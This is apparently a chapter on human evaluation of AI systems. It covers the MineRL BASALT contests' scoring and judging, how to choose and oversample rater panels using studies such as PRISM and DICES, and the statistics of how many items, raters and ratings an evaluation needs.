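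Shah and colleagues warn that a second round of judging might have ranked the top three differently. They had already seen that a ranking based on too few comparisons can be unstable. During the contest, entrants and other volunteers supplied judgements for a public leaderboard. Its order turned out to be completely different from the final one, so entrants who had used it to decide which changes to keep were relying on noise.

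### Combining scores across tasks

A team's overall result was the average of its four task scores, so the organisers first had to put the tasks on a common scale. In the proposal, they planned to use the usual method, which is to subtract the task's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating the overall result.

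This method fails when all the agents perform about equally. Suppose every agent fails to build a house, and the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that happens to be 0.2 above average would get a normalised score of 2, as if it had built by far the best house. The organisers therefore set a minimum for the number they divided by:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(sd, 1)

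With this floor, the lucky agent gets 0.2. This seems sensible, because the uncertainty in a single agent's TrueSkill score was typically around 0.7, far larger than the gap.

The floor affected the house task in 2021. Scores for that task have a standard deviation of only about 0.09 in the published table, and they would be further apart if the organisers had divided by the actual spread. All the agents were bad at building houses, so the task had almost no effect on the result.

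But the floor also reduced the influence of FindCave and the animal pen, where the standard deviations were about 0.55 and 0.75. It barely affected the waterfall scores, which were more widely spread. This gave the waterfall task more weight than the others, which helped KAIROS. Dividing each column of the published table by its own standard deviation shows roughly how the methods would have ranked without the floor. Obsidian would have won with an average of about 1.3, and KAIROS would have come fourth with about 0.5.

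Removing the floor also magnifies the noise in the house scores, so coming first without it does not make obsidian the rightful winner. But obsidian still comes first if the floor applies only to the house task. The judges' answers are the same in every version, so the choice of winner depended partly on the rule for combining tasks. An evaluator should fix this rule before seeing any results, then report whether the winner changes under other reasonable rules or when any one task is left out.

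### The 2022 contest

The organisers kept the four tasks for 2022 but replaced the small group of contractors who had served as judges with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Workers could take part only if they had completed more than 10,000 jobs, had at least 99 percent of their work accepted and passed a quiz on Minecraft basics.

Each worker saw two videos labelled "Left Player" and "Right Player", both recorded in the same world. The evaluation software chose pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. The worker first answered questions about specific achievements, such as whether each player had created a waterfall, and then compared the players on points such as location. Finally, the worker chose the better player overall or a draw, and had to give a reason of at least 100 characters.

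Milani and colleagues, who ran the contest, read these reasons and removed 417 low-quality answers, including some with duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. They found that the written reasons helped substantially with filtering, and they recommend the method for future contests. No single worker gave more than about 10 percent of the answers, but around ten workers gave over 100 each, together making up at least a third of the data. TrueSkill treats each answer as separate evidence, so its uncertainty estimates are probably too small.

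Workers chose a draw in 28 percent of comparisons for FindCave, 31 percent for the waterfall and 44 percent for each of the pen and the house. In 2021, the draw rate had been 80 percent. The new form may have helped judges see differences, but the agents had also improved, and the organisers acknowledge that the change of judges may explain the drop. The data cannot separate these explanations. Draws were probably more common in the two building tasks because most agents failed at them, so judges had to choose between two failures. The organisers collected extra answers for both tasks because draws did little to settle the ranking.

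For the first time, the ranking included two human players, both of them organisers, and an agent that pressed buttons at random.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
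| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The organisers' text gives GoUp a score of 2.09, which is neither the average of its task scores nor their sum, 2.91. The table is the better guide.)

GoUp's victory was much more secure than KAIROS's had been, because it would have come first even if any one task had been left out. But it was still well behind both humans. Adding these reference players is an easy way to recover some of the information that paired judgements lose. Without them, a reader would know that GoUp was the best entry but not whether it was any good. The random agent is also a check on the judges, since a panel that often preferred it would not be paying attention.

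The averages from the two years cannot be compared, because each one measures performance relative to a different group. GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 and KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 therefore don't show that the two performed similarly. To measure progress, the organisers would have had to include some of the 2021 agents in the 2022 comparisons.

### What the judges could not see

The organisers hoped to find out which methods were good at learning from human feedback. The judges saw only videos, so they could not tell what had produced an agent's behaviour.

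Both winning entries relied heavily on hand-written instructions. In 2021, KAIROS trained one program on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise scenes such as caves and mountains, and another to move around by imitating human players. The team wrote the rules for many of the remaining steps by hand. For example, when the first program identified with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave, a script made the agent throw its snowball to end the task. In 2022, GoUp's agent learned to explore and to recognise animals and flat ground, but it built houses by following fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors.

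This was within the rules, and the judges were right to prefer a scripted house to no house. But we learn little about how to train an assistant to be helpful from a script that builds a Minecraft house. The entries that relied most on feedback did badly. In 2022, a team again called KAIROS trained its agent partly on people's choices between pairs of videos, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into rewards. Its agent averaged −0.36, slightly below the baseline. Another team, KABasalt, also tried to learn from preferences and averaged −0.38.

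The organisers had expected this tension and set aside separate prizes for research. A group of advisers read descriptions of the methods, watched the agents, and gave prizes to KAIROS, KABasalt and UniTeam. The advisers could therefore reward an interesting method that had performed badly, though their choices were also a matter of opinion.

A direct test of feedback compares the same agent with and without it. NotYourRL, the third-placed team in 2021, came close to running this test. The team trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled the clips with simple rules. The rules always ranked clips of human players above clips of the team's agent, and clips of the agent above clips of random play. They also ranked later clips from an attempt above earlier ones, on the assumption that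 most of the progress comes near the end.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks. But training on its predictions did not visibly improve the agent, so the team used only imitation in the final entry. The team suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. For example, a reward model can learn that smooth movement usually means a human player without learning what a waterfall is. Its accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that it can guide an agent towards a better waterfall. The team thought real human judgements would probably have worked better but did not test this.

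The organisers could have tested learning more directly by announcing a fifth task after the deadline and giving every team's training code the same amount of human feedback on it. A script for building houses would have been useless on the new task, so teams would have needed code that could learn it from feedback. The organisers did retrain the leading entries, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, but only to check that the submitted code produced the submitted agents.

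### BEDD and later uses of the benchmark

In 2023, the organisers released the material from the second contest as a dataset called *BEDD*. It contains nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, along with the keys they pressed, and all 3,049 comparisons that judges made between 17 players. Researchers with a new agent can record it in the same test worlds and have judges compare it with these players, without paying again for the original comparisons, which cost the organisers nearly $15,000.

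The dataset also includes the judges' answers to the detailed questions, which bring the total to 27,905 comparisons. These answers can show why an agent won or lost. For example, GoUp created waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but Milani and colleagues found that it did much worse at choosing a location and taking a picture, the parts of the task that depend most on taste. In FindCave, it was reasonably good at reaching places where caves were likely but poor at finding the caves, which suggests its cave detector was at fault.

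The judges' written reasons show that a player could win a comparison without finishing the task. In one waterfall comparison, the judge complained that the player on the left could not even climb a mountain. The player on the right won because it could at least find its way around, although it "didn't finish the tasks".

Researchers have since used the tasks to study why agents fail. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) traced some of the 2022 baseline's failures to its short memory. The agent could use only a brief stretch of recent video, which made it hard to carry out a long plan such as building a pen.

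The benchmark was still in use in October 2026, when Ryu, Chen and colleagues tested an agent called Mirror on it (*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, 2026). One of Mirror's two models generates a video of how the task should look from the agent's current position, and the other chooses the keys and mouse movements needed to follow it. The second model starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns by trying to follow the generated videos, without rewards or recordings of what human players pressed.

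Ryu and colleagues ran the agents in the 11 test worlds for each task and counted how often the agents met fixed criteria for success, rather than using a panel.

| Task | Mirror | GoUp | UniTeam | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 36% | 64% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

By this measure, Mirror is nearly as good as humans at finding caves. It also matches GoUp at making waterfalls without using a script, whereas GoUp's method is partly scripted. None of the learned agents in the study completed a pen or a house. With only 11 worlds per task, one extra success adds 9 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

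Success rates measure absolute performance, which paired judgements do not, and they are much easier to collect. But they leave out most of what made the tasks hard to specify. The clearest example is GoUp's houses, which met the success criteria in 91 percent of the test worlds, close to the human rate of 100 percent. The 2022 judges, who also considered whether a house suited its village and how good it looked, gave GoUp a score of 1.11 for the task and the two humans 2.28 and 2.34.

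## Choosing who sits on the panel

Judges in the 2022 BASALT contest compared Minecraft videos, so it made sense to require them to pass a quiz on the game. It is harder to say who should judge replies to the user who wants to quit their job. A careers adviser, an employment lawyer and someone who once resigned with no savings would each notice different things, so the evaluator has to choose judges based on the question the panel must answer.

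### Matching the panel to the question

If the question is which reply users prefer, the panel should consist of people who might send the kind of message being answered. They are the best judges of whether a reply seems clear, kind or worth reading. But they may miss errors in subjects they don't know, and they may like things that are bad for them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) give the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can do harm. They also found that the priorities people stated in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a chatbot's reply. An evaluator should therefore show users real replies as well as ask what they value.

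A panel that checks replies for hidden errors needs trained specialists, such as an employment lawyer who knows when a stated notice period is wrong. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in-house safety specialists and over 100 ordinary raters judged 350 chatbot conversations. In 30 percent of the conversations, the specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority of ordinary raters chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. The specialists may have recognised dangers that the others missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy, since such specialists also write the company's rating guidelines. Their training does not help them judge whether a layperson would understand a reply or feel insulted by it.

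A panel that judges harm needs people whom the harm would affect. In the study of cultural images, blind participants knew that a braille notetaker should not have a laptop's screen, but a sighted rater might not have questioned the screen. But affected people may not know how common a problem is, and they cannot speak for groups they don't belong to.

A government deciding whether to offer an AI careers adviser might want to know if the public would accept it. For that, it needs a panel sampled from the population. Such a panel can give the decision some legitimacy, but it can't show that the advice is correct, and a harm to a small group will barely change its average rating.

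Many evaluations need more than one of these panels. The evaluator should report each panel's results separately, because an average of a lawyer's score for accuracy and a user's score for tone measures neither accuracy nor tone.

### Recruiting enough people from a small group

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 people whether an assistant's job advice is acceptable, drawing them in proportion to a population in which 8 percent belong to an ethnic minority. The panel will include 16 minority raters. Say 8 of them approve of the advice, compared with 138 of the other 184 raters, or 75 percent. The margin of error for an approval rate is roughly:

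margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who approve and n is the number of raters. For the minority, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 16), or 24.5 percentage points, so their true approval rate could be from about 25 to 75 percent. The gap between the groups is 25 points with a margin of 25.3, so the evaluator cannot be confident that a gap exists.

The solution is to oversample the minority, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give. With 100 raters from each group and the same approval rates, the minority's margin falls to 9.8 points. The gap is now 25 points, give or take 13. But the average across the panel is 62.5 percent, which is wrong for the population because half the raters come from 8 percent of it. Reweighting corrects this by counting each group according to its true share:

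0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 75% = 73%

The overall figure becomes less certain because the panel now has fewer raters from the majority group. The table shows the margins of error, in percentage points, for three ways of choosing the 200 raters.

| Minority raters | Other raters | Margin for minority | Margin for others | Margin for population, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 24.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
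| 50 | 150 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 7.8 |

Recruiting 50 minority raters is a good compromise if the evaluator needs both figures, since it nearly halves the margin of error for the minority and hardly affects the one for the population.

Reweighting a panel corrects its proportions but cannot make its members typical of their groups. For example, people from a minority group who do paid tasks online may be younger or better educated than the rest of that group. Kirk and colleagues faced this problem when they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They tried to match 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots that used the same dataset, these were the two countries where census matching was feasible. The two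 samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. They also ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere, balancing them by gender where possible.

### Planning a comparison between groups

An evaluator who wants to compare groups should first name the characteristics that might affect the judgements and say why. For job advice, savings and dependants may matter more than ethnicity, since someone with a month's rent in the bank will see the risk of quitting differently from someone with a year's. The evaluator then divides the population into strata, or groups to recruit separately, and sets a quota for each. The evaluator should also write down in advance which groups to compare and on which question, because testing 20 unrelated differences at the usual 5 percent level can be expected to produce about one that looks real by chance.

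Each rating should stay linked to an anonymous record of the rater's characteristics, and all the groups should judge the same items. In PRISM, the dataset by Kirk and colleagues, participants chose their own topics. The researchers point out that if men asked about aliens more often, and a model knew little about the subject, men would give that model lower scores. This gap could appear even if men and women would rate the same answer alike.

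In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had raters in India and the United States judge the same 990 chatbot conversations. Each of the two rounds had 96 raters, and 40 of them answered 24 safety questions about each conversation. About a quarter of the conversations received nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. A panel of three to five people, the usual size, could easily have missed such a split.

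The researchers also measured how much pairs of raters differed on the same conversation. Their figures imply that two American raters differed on about one of the 24 questions and two Indian raters on just over two. They report that women agreed with one another more than men did, but in their breakdown most of this difference came from India, where pairs of men differed on about three questions and pairs of women on fewer than two. In the US, both figures were about one. The men who differed most came from a recruitment pool with only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined, so a few individuals may have produced much of the apparent gender effect. The researchers also describe a difference between recruitment platforms as significant in the abstract but as not statistically significant in the results section.

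The DICES dataset, which the same research group released in 2023, made it easier to compare groups of raters. One part covers 990 conversations and 173 raters. For the other part, which has 350 conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues planned to recruit 120 Americans, aiming for ten in each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every rater in this part judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups could not come from their having seen different conversations. With so many ratings per conversation, researchers can also draw smaller panels from the data to see how their results would vary.

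The final panel was less balanced than planned. The researchers recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The original panel had 62 women and 61 men, but 14 of the 19 people removed were men, which left 57 women and 47 men. The youngest age group ended up with 49 raters and the oldest with 27. Evaluators should recruit more people than they need in each group and check the balance again after removing anyone.

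### What a demographic label predicts

The DICES researchers found that some demographic characteristics affected safety judgements more than others. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) supports this with a study of how people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the labels, leaving 8 percent for the annotators' demographics and everything else. The annotators' age and gender made no significant difference.

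Ethnicity did affect the labels. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator, while the odds for a Latino annotator were 0.46 times as high as for a White annotator. If a White annotator had a 20 percent chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about a 58 percent chance and a Latino annotator about a 10 percent chance. The share of variation is small despite this large effect probably because most tweets were clear to everyone. Ethnicity would then change the label mainly in borderline cases, which are the ones an evaluator most needs a panel for.

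One or two members of a group cannot represent the whole group on a panel, because even a real difference between groups may be a poor guide to an individual's view. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another find a reply offensive. Someone who guessed each person's view from their group's majority would be wrong about 40 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second. Treating a group average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research that found that differences between individual annotators often exceed those between demographic groups.

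Narrower groups sometimes predict ratings better. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applied the DICES approach to AI-generated images, using an index that is higher when members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. The youngest raters scored 1.03, close to no difference, but young Black raters scored 1.38. Looking only at age would have hidden this agreement. The study compared many combinations, though, so its highest scores are probably partly luck.

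Each added characteristic also leaves fewer people in each group. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analysed a dataset of image ratings whose designers crossed two genders, five ethnicities and three age groups, giving 30 combinations. A panel of 200 would have six or seven raters in each. If half the raters in one combination approved of an item, the margin of error would be nearly 40 percentage points. An evaluator with a panel of this size should choose one or two combinations in advance, state the reason, and oversample them.

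### How the panel can change the winner

In the PRISM study, participants talked with 21 language models on topics they chose, and rated up to four replies to each opening message. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But rankings based on samples of 100 people were noisy, so chance may explain some of these shifts.

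Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different panels choose a model for everyone. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people, had each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and looked at how other participants in the same country had rated that model. Small panels were more likely to choose poorly. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well.

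One result for the US shows why an evaluator should look beyond the overall average. Panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated more highly than those chosen by panels of 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off with the white panels' choices.

No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US was participants' first choice only 45 percent of the time when they saw its reply. The models are now old, but the simulation would work equally well with new ones.

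### When the items are too alike

A diverse panel cannot show its differences if all the items reflect similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, the evaluator will not discover that some users would prefer a reply based on their faith.

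Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to see how much their preferences vary. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, such as tradition or individual freedom, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models' replies matched only 41 percent of people's preferences, measured on two broad dimensions of values.

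The researchers next tested whether PRISM's replies were varied enough to reveal such preferences. They replaced the human raters with a language model told to choose whichever reply was closer to a given value, such as tradition. Further training on these consistent labels barely moved other models towards the chosen value. When the replies came from a model asked to write four that "represent diverse values", the trained models beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same language model chose the preferred replies in both cases, so the failure was probably caused by the similarity of PRISM's replies rather than by its panel.

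The researchers used this method to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgments on the same prompt. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this subset representative because, unlike their survey samples, it does not match the population on education or region.

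*PLURAL* (2026), which describes another international dataset, repeats the criticism that PRISM lacks diverse values and relies too heavily on Western countries. Its researchers also used Community Alignment for comparison, but kept only the prompts that annotators had written themselves, because annotators had been asked to write about topics that mattered to them. Some of the ready-made prompts might have had little to do with values. This still left 53,988 rows of data for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

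### Working conditions and careless answers

Pay differs widely between studies. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, while Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's education and country. Neither study tested whether higher pay improves the answers, but pay probably affects who takes part. Paying by the item instead of the hour rewards people for rushing.

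Some items may distress the people who judge them. The consent form for DICES warned raters that the conversations were adversarial, meaning that people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers. About a fifth of the 350 conversations contained what specialists considered extreme harm, and nearly 22 percent concerned race. The raters best placed to recognise racial abuse may also be those it hurts most. An evaluator should let raters skip items without losing pay, but record which items each rater skips. If the most affected people avoid the worst items, the remaining ratings will make those items look milder than they are.

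Language affects both who can join the panel and what they rate. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, who may not be typical of people in countries where most speak another language. Zhang and colleagues had professional translators put their survey prompts and replies into four other languages. They also found that some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi than in English. Raters therefore see what a Hindi speaker would receive only if the model is prompted in Hindi, not if its English replies are translated.

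Raters can also paste in answers from a chatbot, which replaces a human judgement with a model's. If models' judgements vary as little as their replies did in Zhang and colleagues' study, a panel that relies on them will seem to agree more than its members do. Kirk and colleagues discouraged pasting before their survey, and Zhang and colleagues had people check the annotators' written explanations, but neither group reported how common pasting was. Written reasons helped the BASALT organisers filter out careless answers. They may also expose pasting when different people give nearly identical ones, though fluent writing alone is not evidence of it.

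Checking whether raters answer repeated items consistently is a fairer test of quality than removing raters who disagree with the majority, because it does not penalise unusual views. In the India–US study, 19 raters took part in both rounds, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Raters averaged about 10,000 answers per round, so ten contradictions are a minor concern, but 3,199 suggest that the rater was guessing or had come to understand the questions differently.

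### Panels of two people

Many evaluations still rely on the researchers themselves or on their colleagues. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether language models comfort people instead of helping them. In one of their examples, a user has just lost their job, is scared, and has two months of savings. They scored 4,134 replies from 18 models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged whether a useful answer would remain if the purely supportive sentences were deleted.

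Ariel and Laban had also written the scenarios and the rubric, and they acknowledge that this makes high agreement between them almost inevitable. They therefore paid two people on Prolific to score 191 of the replies. The outside raters' average scores agreed closely with Ariel and Laban's, with a weighted kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On the harder prompts, the outside raters judged that the strongest group of models failed to help in 8.3 percent of cases, while Ariel and Laban put the figure at 4.2 percent. The difference could be a single reply out of 24. Both pairs of raters found that the strongest models failed least often.

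In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) studied a program that decides whether a language model should help, refuse or ask for more information. Their panel was two unpaid volunteers from their own institution. Each volunteer rated 528 replies on safety, usefulness and three other qualities, without seeing the other's scores or knowing which action was correct. The two then settled 100 items together, probably those they disagreed on most, following rules the researchers had set in advance.

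The ratings showed that the program made worse choices when it saw only the written policy and two signals from inside the model than when it had full information about the request. Each volunteer's scores alone gave the same result. But Li and Shen did not check the ratings with anyone outside their institution, and they recorded no demographic information. They also did not require the volunteers to have expertise in the subjects of the replies, so they treat the "factuality" scores as a check for consistency with the information provided, not as proof that the replies were true.

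Panels like these can show that two people can apply a rubric consistently and that one system scores better than another on it. Ariel and Laban's outside raters strengthen their case, because people who had not written the rubric reached similar scores. Neither panel can show what users prefer or how opinions differ between groups. Ariel and Laban accept that some users might want a gentler, less practical reply than the kind that scores well on their rubric.

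## How many items, raters and ratings are needed

Ariel and Laban scored over 4,000 replies, but they were the only two raters. To describe the size of an evaluation like this, a report needs the number of items (N), ratings per item (K) and total raters (R). Researchers often leave out R. If a study has 100 summaries and three ratings of each, three people may have rated everything, or 300 people may have given one rating each. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, checked 95 studies in which people judged automatic summaries and found that only 26 fully described how the items, ratings and raters were arranged.

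### Three sources of error

Suppose raters score an assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and the evaluator averages the scores. If the evaluator repeated the study with new messages and new raters, the average would come out slightly different. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, has three parts:

variance of the average = v_item / N + v_rater / R + v_rest / (N × K)

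Here v_item is the variance between items, which arises because the assistant answers some messages better than others. The variance between raters, v_rater, is large when some people give much higher scores than others. All other variance, such as that from one rater's reaction to one reply, is included in v_rest. The formula assumes that the evaluator picks items and raters at random and divides the work equally.

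Suppose we have a budget of 1,000 ratings, with v_item = 0.5 and v_rest = 1, ignoring differences between raters for now. If raters judge 1,000 items once each, the variance is 0.5/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.0015. If they judge 200 items five times each, it is 0.5/200 + 1/1,000 = 0.0035. The v_rest term is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total number of ratings. The second design has a higher variance because it uses fewer items.

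Now suppose that v_rater = 0.2. The table shows the result for panels of 5 and 100 people.

| Design | Raters | Items' part | Raters' part | Remainder | Total | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0415 | 0.40 |
| 200 items, 5 ratings each | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0435 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.12 |
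| 200 items, 5 ratings each | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.15 |

With five raters, the choice between the two designs hardly matters. Even a million ratings from the same five people would leave a margin of 0.39 points. Uneven workloads widen the margin. If one of the five does half the work and the others share the rest equally, the raters contribute as much to the margin as 3.2 raters with equal workloads would.

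### What cancels when the same raters judge both systems

Most evaluators want to compare systems. If the same raters judge both systems, their general harshness cancels out, as it does in paired judgements, but a rater who likes one system's style will still distort the difference. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain this for psychology experiments in which each person takes part under two conditions. The standard error includes random error and differences in how people respond to the two conditions, but not differences in their average level.

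Suppose 0.15 of the 0.2 for v_rater comes from differences in how harsh raters are in general, and 0.05 from differences in how much they like a particular system. If a separate group of five people judges each system, the raters contribute 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08 to the variance of the difference. If the same five people judge both, they contribute 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02. Using the same people therefore cuts the margin of error from raters alone from 0.55 to 0.28 points, and only adding raters can reduce it further.

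Using the same messages for both systems helps in a similar way. A difficult message lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels. The remaining variation comes from messages that suit one system better than the other.

A rater's harshness does not cancel out when the evaluator checks whether a single system reaches a fixed standard, such as an average of 4 out of 5. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) therefore calculates two kinds of error. The relative error includes only effects that involve the patient, such as a rater scoring one patient unusually high. The absolute error adds effects that are the same for every patient, such as a rater's general harshness.

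Steen and Markert measured how often a standard analysis finds a false difference between systems when it ignores raters' preferences for particular systems. They fitted a statistical model to real ratings of summaries, then used it to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A test at the 5 percent level should find a false difference in about 5 percent of such studies. With only three raters in the whole study, the standard analysis found one in about 40 percent, largely because it counted three people's tastes as 300 independent pieces of evidence about each system. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

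### Studies of more items against more ratings

According to the formula, adding items helps more than repeating ratings, and Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the same with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, and the researchers converted the errors into scores. The study covered 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. Three translators judged each document, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

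The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing samples of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference between two systems in one study went in the same direction in a second study. For the same number of ratings, judging a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice. Rankings were also more stable when the same person judged every system's translation of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without this rule.

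Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per translation, all from experts, and warn that other tasks may behave differently. But Steen and Markert found a similar advantage when 60 people recruited online judged summaries. Those raters often disagreed about individual summaries. Yet when the researchers split the 1-to-7 scores into two halves with no raters or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at about 0.95. This correlation covers only four systems and a set of human-written summaries.

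Other simulations seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues asked how much data an evaluator needs to tell which of two programs better reproduces human ratings. They fitted distributions to existing datasets, including 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and generated artificial ratings from those distributions. One simulated program's ratings followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while the other's followed a slightly altered version. A good design should therefore show that the first program is better.

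The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on how the researchers scored the programs. One measure was the mean absolute error, the average gap between a program's mean rating of an item and the human mean. More ratings per item made its results clearer, and even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings of each. Another measure counted the items on which each program came closer to the human mean. It worked better with more items, because a small change in an item's mean rating seldom changes which program is closer.

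*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used categorical instead of numerical ratings, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one measure. The smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

Homan and colleagues treated each rating as if it came from a new person, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used DICES, the set of chatbot conversations from the previous section, in which every rater judged every conversation. In one simulation, they sampled raters and kept each rater's ratings together, so a harsh rater was harsh on every conversation. In the other, they sampled ratings separately for each conversation, so a rater's harshness did not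 carry over from one conversation to the next. To simulate the weaker program's ratings, they copied human ratings and randomly altered 30 percent of them.

Keeping each rater's ratings together made the same data less conclusive. For mean absolute error, detecting the weaker program took 1,000 ratings in both simulations, but the best K rose from 40 to 100. When the researchers altered only 20 percent of the ratings, the required number rose from 1,000 to 2,500. On the toxicity data, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the required number of ratings by two to five times. The best K there rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error but stayed at 1 for accuracy, which compares the most common label in each program's ratings with the most common human label.

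The evidence for larger budgets is stronger than the evidence for more ratings per item (K). On DICES, the best K rose for only two of the seven measures that could detect the weaker program in both simulations. The highest K tested was 100, so the true best might be higher. Each program also supplied K ratings of its own per item, so the benefit of a high K did not come from the human ratings alone.

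A budget of 1,000 ratings at K = 100 also covers only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the altered ratings were spread randomly over all the conversations. A real program may do well on most messages and fail badly on a few, and a test with ten items could easily miss those failures.

### Average quality and the spread of opinion

The studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average quality, so a poor estimate for one document did little harm as long as errors canceled out across documents. Mean absolute error requires a good estimate for every item, because errors on different items do not cancel out.

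Suppose that people are evenly split on whether each reply in a set is offensive. One program correctly predicts that 50 percent will find each reply offensive, and another predicts 60 percent. With five ratings per reply, the observed share can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, and both programs will miss it by exactly 18.75 points on average. Even with a million replies, the evaluator could not tell from these errors which program was right. With 100 ratings per reply, the average errors are about 4 points for the correct program and 10 for the other, so the better program is obvious.

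An evaluator who wants to know which of two assistants gives better job advice on average should therefore collect one rating for each of many replies. Measuring how much people disagree about a reply takes many ratings of that reply. An evaluator who wants to do both could collect single ratings for most items and 50 or 100 ratings for each item in a small random sample. All of these designs need enough different raters, which a large K guarantees, unlike a large N.

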